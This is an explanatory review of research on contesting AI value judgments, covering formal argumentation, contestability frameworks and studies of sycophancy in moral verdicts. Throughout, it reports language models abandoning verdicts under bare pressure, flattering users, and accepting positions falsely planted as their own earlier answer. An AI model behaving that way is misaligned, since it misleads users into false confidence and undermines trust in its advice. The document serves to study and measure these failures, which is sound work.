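# Contesting AI value judgments through formal argumentation and structured appeals

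## What it means to contest an AI's value judgment

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions as readily as factual ones. Users ask whether they should report a colleague, or whether it is fair to leave one child more money than another. A value judgment, or verdict for short, is an answer about what someone ought to do or whether something is right, fair or acceptable. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) describes two settings where verdicts matter: when models advise people facing a dilemma, and when autonomous agents have to settle moral questions while acting in a person's place.

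Contestation means challenging an AI's verdict on stated grounds and asking for a response and, if the challenge succeeds, a correction, known as redress. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI older than today's language models, represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and supplies rules for working out which arguments stand. Several research groups now propose using it to handle challenges to AI systems. They hope a user will be able to change a verdict by giving a good reason but not by merely insisting.

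### Maya's promise

Maya promised her brother not to reveal that he lost his job. His wife, who does not know, is about to sign a mortgage. A user asks a language model what Maya should do. Three arguments bear on the answer:

- **a**: Maya should keep the secret, because she promised.
- **b**: Maya should tell the wife, because the wife would otherwise take on a debt she would refuse if she knew.
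- **c**: The brother will tell his wife before she signs.

The model says "keep the secret". Arguments a and b pull in opposite directions, and c relieves the conflict: if the wife will hear the news from her husband in time, Maya can keep her word at no cost to anyone. The user then sends one of two replies:

- **d**: "He has now said he will not tell her."
- **e**: "I feel you are wrong and my friends agree."

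Both replies are attempts to get the same change. But d is a fact about the case that contradicts c. Reply e is a report that some people hold a different view, without their reasons for holding it.

On receiving d, the model owes the user a fresh look at its answer, because that answer relied on c, which no longer holds. It has no such obligation on receiving e. Reconsidering may not change the answer, however. Without c, the wife is set to sign in ignorance, so b regains its full force, but Maya still made a promise. Someone who ranks promises very high could fully accept d and still advise silence.

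### No answer key

Had the user disputed a date or a sum, someone could look it up. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show how much work a checkable fact does in a dispute. They study automated decisions such as loan refusals, and separate contestation from recourse. A person seeking recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change, perhaps by paying off another debt. A person contesting it maintains that the refusal was a mistake. To define "mistake" they give each applicant an unobserved attribute *y*, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The correct decision simply equals *y*, and a refusal is open to challenge when it differs from *y*. (A weaker ground for challenge compares the refusal with what the applicant's true details would warrant, given the level of risk the bank has chosen to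 accept.)

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to the bank's ethical norms, such as the complaint that its risk threshold is unfair, but a moral verdict invites exactly those challenges. Nothing in Maya's case corresponds to *y*. Even if the couple later lost the house, that would show the harm silence had done, but not whether keeping the promise was worth it.

The framework from Freiesleben and colleagues does carry over in one respect, because moral verdicts rest partly on facts, and a person can get those facts wrong. They accept several kinds of evidence as grounds for overturning a decision, including incorrect information about the applicant and neglected information that would have changed the outcome. Reply d is close to the first kind. So some challenges to moral verdicts can be checked as readily as a salary figure, but the step from the facts to "ought"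 can't be checked that way.

Evaluators of language models have mostly treated moral questions as if they had an answer key. Of the 69 papers on models' moral competence that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Only 10 asked whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept. Snoswell and colleagues argue that more representative crowds would not solve the problem, because reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, and different ways of aggregating their judgments give different answers, with no neutral way to choose among them. They would instead judge a model roughly as people judge each other, by whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, its reasons are adequate, it treats similar cases consistently, and its mistakes are understandable.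 The acceptable range still rules out some verdicts, such as advising Maya to blackmail her brother.

Even when no one can establish whether a model's verdict is correct, it is still possible to assess how well the model defends it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tests this with nine models and 200 ambiguous dilemmas. A judge model first identifies the pattern of argument behind a verdict, such as argument from consequences. It then asks the model under test the critical questions for that pattern, which are standard questions about where such an argument can fail. Judges score the replies on whether the claims are believable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. A defence from consequences and a defence from duty can both score well. The models generally did well, scoring far above the bottom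 of the scale on every measure. However, the questions come from a judge with no stake in the outcome, unlike a user with a grievance, who may also know something the model does not.

Lack of moral knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models can identify the morally relevant facts of a case and weigh them at or above the level of human experts. However, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a paper in *Nature* by one of its philosophers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argues that current methods fall short of proving moral competence. Either way, a model could set out a, b and c flawlessly and still give in when it receives e.

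### Giving way and changing one's mind

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user beyond what the user's reasons or evidence support. Researchers usually study it on questions with known answers, and their definitions lean on those answers. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, split changes of answer into two kinds. In "unsupported-yielding" the model starts with the correct answer, the user pushes back without adding information, and the model moves to a wrong one. In "rational-updating" the model starts out wrong, receives relevant evidence, and moves to the correct answer. Write *y*\* for the truth, *y*₀ for the first answer and *y*₁ for the second:

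- unsupported-yielding: *y*₀ = *y*\*, then pressure, then *y*₁ ≠ *y*\*
- rational-updating: *y*₀ ≠ *y*\*, then evidence, then *y*₁ = *y*\*

Neither definition works for Maya, since no one can fill in *y*\*. But the part of each definition that describes what the second message contained doesn't depend on *y*\*, and it is enough to define both terms. Capitulation is changing a verdict under pressure that supplies no new reason. Warranted revision is changing a verdict because of a reason or evidence that bears on it, judged by what was available at the time.

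The last condition follows *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), which points out that credible evidence can lead to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true. If the model changes its advice on receiving d, the revision is warranted even if the brother then loses his nerve and confesses to his wife the night before the signing. The word "because" also matters. A model that shifts at any sign of displeasure would shift at d too, and that exchange alone would look like a good response to a good reason. The difference shows only in how the model responds to e.

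Counting e as pure pressure is a mild idealisation. Shapira and colleagues treat a user's bare belief as weak evidence, and on their account a model is sycophantic when it gives that belief too much weight. The same could apply to moral judgments. If several thoughtful friends heard the whole story and all sided with the wife, that might be some sign that the model had undervalued b. But e does not say what the friends heard or what moved them, so as it stands it gives the model nothing to weigh against the promise or the debt. A sensible adviser would probably ask for those details, and the answer might turn out to be d.

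Tests that ignore the difference between d and e do some harm. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) criticize earlier studies for counting any departure from a model's first answer as capitulation. Their own example is whether one may break a promise to prevent significant harm. By the earlier studies' measure, a model that reconsiders on hearing d has failed. Measurements show that sycophancy is common, but training against such a score would produce a stubborn model, which is not a cure. Henselmans and colleagues take the same view of argument in general. Drawing on the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, they hold that dialogue is pointless with someone who hedges forever or who never retracts, however strong the objection. They therefore record shifts of position without counting them as failures.

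### What a contestable system needs

An AI system needs more than good dispositions to be properly contestable. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Imperial College London, lists five requirements. The system needs a model that turns inputs into outputs and a method for explaining either a particular output or the model as a whole. The challenger, who may be a person or another AI system, needs a way to produce grounds for the challenge, and both sides need a way to interact, in ordinary or formal language. Finally, the system needs a method of redress. Ordinary work on explainable AI doesn't require this, so it can tell a person why a decision went against them and still leave the decision unchanged. European data protection law goes further than explanation, since it includes a right to contest certain automated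 decisions.

Leofante and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a bank that uses three rules. The first counts applicants as continuously employed if they are employed and have taken no career breaks. The second grants the loan to continuously employed applicants, and the third refuses everyone else. The bank therefore refuses an applicant who has a job but has taken a career break. A challenge to this decision can have any of three targets.

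The applicant can contest the output, which is the refusal itself. She can do this without being told the reason for it, but knowing the reason helps. If she learns that she was refused because of her career breaks, she can produce evidence that her employer encouraged her to take them for training.

A person can contest the reasoning behind an output. If the applicant's career breaks were parental leave, she can object that counting parental leave as a lack of continuous employment is biased against parents. To do this, she has to see that step in the reasoning. A bare list of influential factors, with "career breaks" at the top, helps her much less.

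A regulator with no particular applicant in mind can contest the whole model by reading its rules and objecting that continuous employment is a poor test of who deserves a loan, or that the bank defines it too strictly.

Redress might consist of rewriting the first rule to exempt breaks for training or parental leave.

Maya's case includes an example of each of the three targets. "No, she should tell" contests the output, reply d contests the reasoning, and "You always put promises above other people's money" contests the whole model. Reply d shows why explanation matters. If the model answers only "keep the secret", a user can't know that the brother's intentions matter to the verdict, and may never think to mention that they have changed.

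The explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. This is harder for a language model than for a bank with three rules, because the reasons the model gives may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that models produced before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. In every model that allowed the comparison, the two relied on different patterns of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. If a model cites c but would have said "keep the secret" regardless, the user's d refutes a sentence in the explanation but not the real basis of the verdict.

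### One case or all of them

A successful challenge can change the verdict in a single case, called local contestation, or the reasoning that the system also uses in later cases, called global contestation. The terms come from *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* by Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), who observe that a purely local correction leaves the underlying logic unchanged, so the system can repeat the mistake.

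What the challenger attacked does not determine how far the resulting change reaches. In the bank example, one parent's complaint about one refusal led to a new rule for everybody. Reply d is local because it concerns one brother and one mortgage. A global challenge to the same verdict could be that a promise of secrecy should not bind when a third person is about to sign a contract without knowing what the secret conceals. If the system accepts that, the next user with a similar secret gets different advice without having to argue for it. Governance scholars want much the same from public institutions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look" and holds that the results of appeals should inform how rules are made.

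Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if a person can inspect its mechanism and, by contesting some aspect of it over one case, produce an updated mechanism that performs better on other cases of the same sort, according to a measure chosen in advance. They apply their method to treatment advice for a brain tumour, where rules reviewed by an oncologist supply the right answers. Moral verdicts have no such answer key for judging whether an updated mechanism performs better. One could instead use some of the standards that Snoswell and colleagues propose, such as consistency across similar cases, but a model can apply a bad principle consistently. If one persuasive user gets a bad principle installed globally, it will also affect people who never saw the argument for it.

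### Where a formal procedure comes in

Shapira et al. and Ma et al. both find that, on factual questions, measures that make a model less deferential to users also tend to make it less responsive to good evidence. This gives some reason not to rely on training sycophancy away, and to look for a remedy that doesn't alter the model's general readiness to change its answers.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, sketch one. A language model writes out the candidate arguments and the links between them, and a separate program follows fixed rules to work out which arguments to accept. In their medical example, the system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats well. If a physician adds the argument that the patient has a contraindication, the program recalculates, and the recommendation may change. Reply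 d likewise adds a single argument against a particular existing one. Reply e names no argument and offers no premise, so in principle the program could not link it to any existing argument, and repeating it more angrily would not change the result.

The central question is whether a formal procedure of this kind can allow warranted revision while preventing capitulation. It could fail in at least two places. First, something has to read the user's words and decide that d attacks c and that e attacks nothing. If a language model does this, its sycophancy may affect that step instead, and it may record e as an argument. Second, tracking the attacks on c cannot resolve the conflict between a and b. Vasileiou and colleagues assign normative judgment to the human in the partnership. That seems right for a physician who is responsible for the patient. It is harder to accept when the human is the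 user disputing the verdict, who could then get any answer by declaring, for example, that promises matter less than debts.

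## What language models do when a user disputes a moral verdict

Reply e in Maya's case, "I feel you are wrong and my friends agree", gives a model no reason to change its verdict. Models often change their verdicts after messages like it anyway, at rates that vary enormously between models. Researchers have done less work on messages like reply d, which do give a reason. Models respond more to good reasons than to bad ones, but they also respond to features of a message that are irrelevant to the quality of its reason.

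### Pressure without reasons

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this, with 972,000 responses from nine models to 3,000 two-option questions. A thousand of the questions were factual. The other 2,000 came from ETHICS, a benchmark that covers commonsense morality, duty, justice and virtue and labels one answer to each question as correct. Each model answered every question first without a note, then with a note above it that attributed one of the options to leading experts or to a large majority of respondents, without giving their reasons. Some notes favoured the labelled answer and others favoured the alternative.

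Kim and Flanigan computed two rates and their ratio:

- the beneficial compliance rate: among questions the model first got wrong, the share it corrected when the note favoured the labelled answer
- the harmful compliance rate: among questions the model first got right, the share it abandoned when the note favoured the other answer
- compliance asymmetry: *A* = beneficial rate / harmful rate

A model with *A* well above 1 yields mainly when yielding improves its answer, while a model with *A* = 1 yields just as readily when yielding makes it worse. With the most strongly worded notes, *A* averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. GPT-4o, for example, corrected 20.9% of its factual errors and gave up 6.4% of its correct factual answers, but on moral questions the rates were 15.3% and 13.1%. More capable models resisted misleading notes better on factual questions but not on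 moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are "direction-blind" about moral pressure.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Before any note appeared, the models matched the moral labels 50.3% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%, so whether a moral answer counted as "right" was close to chance. Both rates therefore measure how often a model drops its answer when a note favours the other option, and *A* will be near 1 however discerning the model is by some other standard. The same effect may appear in the factual results, where Llama-3.2-1B got only 53.0% of the questions right and had an *A* of 1.05.

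Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed, and *A* stayed near 1. But the models matched the labels on only about 51% of those moral questions, so the problem remains. GPT-4o's chance-level score on everyday moral questions is also odd, because other research finds that models identify morally relevant facts as well as experts do. The cause may be the labels or the way Kim and Flanigan turned the items into two-option questions.

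The experiment is more useful as a measure of capitulation, because the note gave no reason and so did little to justify a switch either to the labelled answer or away from it. On moral questions, the rates of both kinds of switch averaged about 37%. The rate of harmful switches, those away from the labelled answer, varied widely between models. It was 10.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and 68.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Several of the models date from 2024. The note also came before the question, so no model was defending an answer it had already given.

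Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised both moral rates to about 51%. An instruction to disregard outside consensus unless evidence supported it cut both to about 17%. Kim and Flanigan then examined 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had followed a misleading note. In about a third of the factual cases, the model reached the correct conclusion and then gave the other answer. On moral questions, models made the note part of their argument more than four-fifths of the time. One reasoned that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted, and therefore morally acceptable. A model that writes out the arguments for a formal procedure could likewise turn such pressure into a premise.

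Real disputes usually last longer than one message. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) assigned models one side of a debate question and had a simulated user reply four times with the same sentence of disagreement. Larger models kept their assigned side far longer. Qwen2.5-7B kept its side for an average of 0.83 turns out of five and switched sides 2.63 times per conversation, while Qwen2.5-72B averaged 4.90 turns and GPT-4o averaged 4.67.

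These scores probably overstate how firmly a model would hold a verdict of its own, because the models had been told to maintain the position. In another part of the test, the user asked a question that assumed a stereotype, then defended the stereotype with anecdotes and supposed studies. GPT-4o challenged it for an average of only 1.23 turns, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for 2.73.

The newest of these models date from early 2025, and later ones may resist pressure for longer. Resisting a user who wants agreement with a stereotype is also easier to assess than keeping to a verdict like Maya's, where a reasonable person might take either side.

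The direction of the user's opinion also matters. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, asked three GPT-5.4 models to rate 25 morally ambiguous actions from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable). In some prompts the user also gave a rating, and in the strongest versions claimed a clear consensus behind it. When the user's rating was −5, the flagship model's average rating fell by between 0.6 and 2.1 points, depending on the moral domain. When the user's rating was +5, the average moved by about a third of a point at most, and not always upwards, even though most of the averages started below zero and so had more room to rise than to fall.

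The models condemned an act at a user's request much more readily than they excused one. If they had only been agreeing with the user, they would have shifted as readily in either direction. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only five scenarios per domain.

### Verdicts that move on their own

Some verdicts change even when no one disputes them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and altered the wording or the point of view while keeping the underlying conflict the same. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial edits but flipped when the point of view changed. A user's objection that retells the story from another person's point of view could therefore change the verdict even if it contains nothing new.

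A test of whether a model capitulates to pressure needs a neutral message for comparison. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses a good design for this. It inserts either "wrong" or "acceptable" as the model's earlier verdict on an action. The user then sends either one of 13 lines of pressure or a neutral line, and asks for a final answer. Any switching after the neutral line comes from being asked again, so only the additional switching after a line of pressure is due to the pressure.

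*SWAY* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by comparing how far a model agrees with a stance when the prompt nudges it towards that stance and when the prompt nudges it away. On the Reddit dilemmas, all six models leaned towards the nudge, from an average of 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral, where 0 means no effect. The same models leaned further when they had to say which of two answers was preferable, with Mistral averaging 1.35, so by this measure moral verdicts are not the most easily swayed.

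### When the user brings an argument

Wang and Koch tested models with arguments as well as bare opinions. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with two options, and asked for an answer on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the first) to 7 (strongly prefer the second). For most models they could read the probability of each of the seven answers directly, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they estimated it from repeated sampling. These probabilities can show that a model has become less sure of its answer even when the answer hasn't changed.

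In one study, each model saw a reminder of its first answer and an argument for a position on the opposite side of the scale, between one and six steps away. Arguments for nearby positions were persuasive. When the position was two steps away, it received 70% of the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew from its first answer, and 80% for Qwen-3.7-Max. When it was four or more steps away, it received hardly any probability in any model.

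Wang and Koch estimated how distant a view had to be before a model became less accommodating of it. The threshold was 2.3 steps for Phi-4, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.5 for GPT-5.4 and 4.6 for Qwen-3.7-Max, so the newer models were open to a wider range of views. The estimates were precise for only five of the eight models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not fit the pattern because it accommodated some distant views more than near ones.

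Models still moved towards distant positions, but they closed a smaller share of the gap. They closed 30 to 50% when the argument asked for a move of one or two steps, and 7 to 24% when it asked for four or more. Simply averaging the old and new views would close the same share at any distance, so the models were discounting distant views. To check whether this was because arguments for extreme positions are worse, Wang and Koch had a model rate every argument for persuasiveness and clarity without telling it the distance. Controlling for these ratings, length and emotional tone changed the effect of distance by only 3 to 19%.

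For contestation, this is a different failure from capitulation. Suppose a model leans strongly towards keeping the brother's secret. If a user sends d and concludes that Maya must tell the wife everything tonight, the user is asking for a move of five or six steps, and the model may not move at all. The same fact might succeed with a milder conclusion, perhaps that Maya should give her brother a deadline, even though d undermines c equally well in both messages. On factual questions, Wang and Koch found no significant distance effect in three of the four models they checked, but they used only 17 questions, too few to establish that the effect is specific to moral questions.

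In their next study, Wang and Koch removed the argument and varied who supposedly held the view. They planted a position the model had not chosen and described it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user, or another AI. GPT-4o came to favour the planted position over its original one in 91% of trials when it was attributed to the model itself, 44% when attributed to the user, and 17% when attributed to another AI. The newer models switched much less often, although GPT-5.4 still did so in 12% of trials and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42% when the position was presented as their own earlier answer.

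Most of the effect came from the word "your". When the prompt to GPT-4o left it out, the rate fell from 80.6% to 13.3%. After a counterargument for their real first answer, seven of the eight models still kept between 26% and 47% of the planted positions, and the small Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. A user could exploit this by writing "earlier you told me Maya should tell", whether or not the model had said so. Any fair procedure for disputes therefore needs a reliable record of what each side has said.

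Wang and Koch also tested models in groups, where a model gave its verdict, read arguments from three peers, and answered again. The two weakest models lost confidence in rough proportion to the number of peers who disagreed. The stronger ones held firm when two of the three peers disagreed, and three of the five were more confident in that case than when all three agreed. When all three disagreed, the stronger models ended up less than 50% confident in their first answer in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the weaker ones.

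Wang and Koch interpret this as social independence. But every peer gave an argument, so a unanimous group also meant three arguments on one side and none on the other, which might sway a sensible judge. The study can't separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of their arguments. Training models to argue better wouldn't obviously fix these habits either, since *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) finds that rewarding models for their own moral argumentation makes them decisive but easily swayed.

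### The same argument inside and outside a conversation

A model may judge an argument differently when a user is arguing for it. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They paired a model's answer and reasoning with a conflicting answer and reasoning from another model, then presented the same question and pair of responses in two ways. In the conversation condition, the conflicting response arrived as a message from the user after the model had answered. In the judging condition, the model saw both responses together, as "first" and "second", with no indication that one was its own.

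Seven of the eight models adopted the conflicting answer more often in conversation than as a judge, though for two of them the overall difference could have been due to chance. GPT-4o-mini did so more often as a judge. The gap was widest in the Llama models. When Llama-3.3-70B's first answer was correct, it abandoned that answer 80.3% of the time in conversation and 43.4% of the time as a judge.

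Kim and Khashabi also tried shorter challenges. In the averages below, net correction is the adoption rate when the model started out wrong minus the rate when it started out right, in percentage points.

| How the conflicting answer reached the model | Adopted | Net correction |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the original, for judging | 43.6% | 24.6 |
| As a user's message with full reasoning | 56.1% | 21.1 |
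| As a formal user's message with the answer only | 24.1% | 15.2 |
| As a flat assertion ("The answer should be C") | 84.5% | 17.1 |

The flat assertion was by far the most effective way to change a model's answer, even though it contained no reasoning. This may be partly because the formal messages told the model to consider its earlier analysis, whereas the assertion sounds like a correction from someone who knows the right answer. When rebuttals did include reasoning, its quality mattered. In a sample of 319 full rebuttals, a separate model scored both sides' reasoning out of 25. Successful rebuttals scored an average of 0.89 points higher than the original answers, and failed ones scored 2.58 points lower.

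The judging prompt asked the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before it answered, while the conversation prompt demanded only a letter, so some of the advantage of judging may come from the chance to reason first. Even so, the result gives some support to having something other than the model in the conversation assess the user's argument. It is unclear whether the result carries over to moral verdicts, because no one could compute a net correction for Maya.

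Hong and colleagues produced a related effect in their debates by changing only the instructions. Models told to reason as a third person called Andrew held their position up to 63.8% longer. However, the simulated user never gave a reason, so the test couldn't show whether models given this instruction would also have resisted a good one.

### How models compare with people

People do not respond perfectly to reasons either, which makes them a useful comparison for models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) made this comparison using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

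The models agreed only slightly with the real posters about which replies were persuasive. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models misjudged 41 to 46% of the replies, compared with about half for random guessing. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had not changed the real poster's mind, and GLM-4.7 rejected about three-fifths of those that had. Posts about values, which made up 45% of the total, produced no more disagreement than posts about facts or policy, which is some evidence against the view that models handle moral persuasion differently from other kinds of persuasion.

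Long replies and replies with links did well with both people and models. People also favoured replies that used words absent from the original post, while models favoured replies that stayed close to its vocabulary. Confident wording helped with people but made no reliable difference to models. However, Chen and colleagues' models were playing someone else, whereas the flat assertions in Kim and Khashabi's experiment challenged the models' own answers.

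The models' low agreement with people means that a user's sense of what is persuasive is a poor guide to what will persuade a model. A user might lose a dispute with an argument that most people would accept. The low agreement doesn't mean that the models judged badly, because a mark on ChangeMyView shows only that a reply changed somebody's mind, whether or not it was a good argument.

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to act as outside observers and predict the poster's reaction. This made every model more resistant to the arguments, but it did not make the models noticeably better at recognising which ones had worked. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's wrongful acceptances fell from 37.6% of all judgments to 8.6%, but its wrongful rejections rose from 8.0% to 38.2%, so its total error hardly changed.

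### What capitulation does to the user

A user who disputes a verdict and sees the model give way may take this as a sign of having been right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Imagine someone trying to work out a rule from examples. After seeing some data *d*₀, she gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She picks a hypothesis *h*\* in accordance with those probabilities and tells a chatbot about it. If the chatbot's next example comes from the real process, her beliefs will move towards the truth as examples accumulate. A sycophantic chatbot instead chooses an example *d*₁ that fits *h*\*. If she mistakes this for independent evidence and updates on it, then averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples she might have received,

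E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

A large group of such people would get no closer to the truth. Each person is mistaken only about where her examples come from, but she grows more certain of her own hypothesis because she keeps receiving examples that fit it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who got random even numbers as further examples, 29.5% found it. Only 5.9% found it with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, similar to the 8.4% with a chatbot told to confirm whatever they guessed. The two chatbots also inflated people's confidence to a similar degree. A moral dilemma has no hidden rule to discover, but users can confuse sources in the same way. If the model drops its verdict after receiving e, the user may count this as independent agreement, when the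 model has only returned the user's own opinion.

Experiments with moral questions show a similar pattern. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, had a small sample of 31 people discuss three moral dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, avoided challenging them, or stayed neutral. The two sycophantic styles made people more confident in their decisions and less open-minded. Participants felt supported but found these conversations unproductive. The neutral AI was uncomfortable at first but led to better deliberation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real conflict from their past, and sycophantic replies left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more, which gives developers little commercial reason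 to reduce the sycophancy.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports more favourable results. Across a broad set of decision tasks, consulting an AI made people's choices less polarised on average, and more accurate where a correct answer existed. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect but didn't reverse it. A somewhat sycophantic adviser may therefore still be better than none, because it also supplies information. The paper notes that sycophancy could do more harm on matters close to a person's identity or self-image. A dispute over whether someone has treated their family decently is a likely example.

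## Telling warranted revision from capitulation

A developer who wants a model to hold firm against reply e and reconsider on reply d needs a way to score both responses. On factual questions, researchers usually check whether the model's final answer is correct. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, SycEval, in which a change from a wrong answer to a right one is "progressive" and the reverse is "regressive". The overall sycophancy rate was about 58%, but most of the changes counted as sycophancy were progressive, so they left the model with a better answer.

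Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, keeps the two directions apart. When a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user expresses doubt, cites an authority who disagrees, or proposes a particular wrong option. When the model answers incorrectly, the user proposes the right option. Correction selectivity is then

*S* = *U* − *F*

where *U* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects after the right suggestion, and *F* is the share of correct answers it abandons after the wrong one. (Compliance asymmetry is a ratio of two similar rates.) Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, reanalysed Sinha's data on seven models and tested three small ones themselves. Four of the ten show how much a single score can hide:

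| Model | Abandoned a correct answer (*F*) | Accepted a correction (*U*) | Selectivity (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

SmolLM3 accepted every option the user proposed, whether it was a correction or an error. GPT-4o-mini rejected about two-thirds of the corrections, but it kept only 38% of its correct answers under all three kinds of pressure. A specific wrong suggestion rarely changed its answer, so doubt or an appeal to authority often did.

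None of these suggestions came with a reason. A model scores well by checking the proposed option against what it already knows, but Maya's case has no correct option to recognise. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) add in *ELEPHANT* that measures tied to a ground truth miss the sycophancy that protects a user's self-image, which is often at stake when people ask whether they behaved well. Reporting two rates is still useful for moral verdicts, but the rates have to depend on what the user supplied.

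### Judging the message

Shapira and colleagues hold that whether a revision is warranted depends on the support available at the time. If so, revisions should not be scored by their outcome, even where an answer key exists. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to conversations in which a simulated user and a model take five turns each. A second model then checks the transcript against ten rules. One rule is that the model should not change a position it had grounds for because of insistence, distress or status alone. Another is that it should change its position when new facts, context or reasoning warrant it. In the paper's example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should not accept this just because the lead says "I need you to take my side", but it should accept it on the basis of a verified message in which the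 colleague admits it.

These rules can be applied without knowing the correct answer, but someone still has to judge whether a message bears on the question. On held-out conversations, the judge model's sycophancy scores agreed with human scores at a weighted kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with each other at about the same level on a separate set, so they also have trouble telling a reason from mere pressure.

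A message can also sound like a reason without giving one. Shapira and colleagues tested follow-ups that claimed, for instance, that the wording ruled out the other choices, without saying how. Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer 72.1% of the time after such messages, compared with 38.1% after pushback that gave no rationale. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 89.7% and 84.7%. A system prompt asking Llama to consider whether the user was correct before agreeing cut its rate to 25.1% after pushback with no rationale, but only to 79.2% after messages that claimed to give a reason.

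The moral equivalent would be "Maya should tell, because honesty requires it here." That sounds more like an argument than e does, but it adds little if the model has already considered the wife's interest in knowing. So the first criterion for a warranted revision needs to be fairly strict. The message must supply a premise that the model had not already considered, and that premise must affect the verdict, so sending d a second time meets neither condition.

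### The same reason from a different speaker

A second test keeps the reason the same and changes who gives it. If d moves the model further when the user says it than when a stranger does, the model is responding to something besides the reason. BASIL, a framework that Katherine Atwell and colleagues published in 2026, combines this test with a check on whether the model's change of mind is consistent with the probabilities it assigns.

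Let *X* be the claim that Maya should tell the wife. BASIL first asks the model three separate questions. How probable is *X*? If *X* is true, how probable is it that the brother refuses to tell her himself? How probable is that if *X* is false? Suppose the model answers 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the probability of *X* that the model ought to reach once it knows d:

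*P*\*(*X* | d) = (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

Next, the model states its revised probability directly, under three conditions:

- neutral: suppose the brother refuses to tell his wife
- third-party: Daniel believes Maya should tell, because the brother refuses to
- user: I believe Maya should tell, because the brother refuses to

Suppose the model sees the same reason in all three conditions and answers 0.60 in the neutral condition, 0.65 when someone other than the user holds the belief, and 0.80 when the user holds it. The descriptive measure converts these to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which gives 0.41, 0.62 and 1.39. The total shift from the neutral to the user condition is 0.98. Of this, 0.21 appears when anyone holds the belief, and the other 0.77 appears only when that person is the user.

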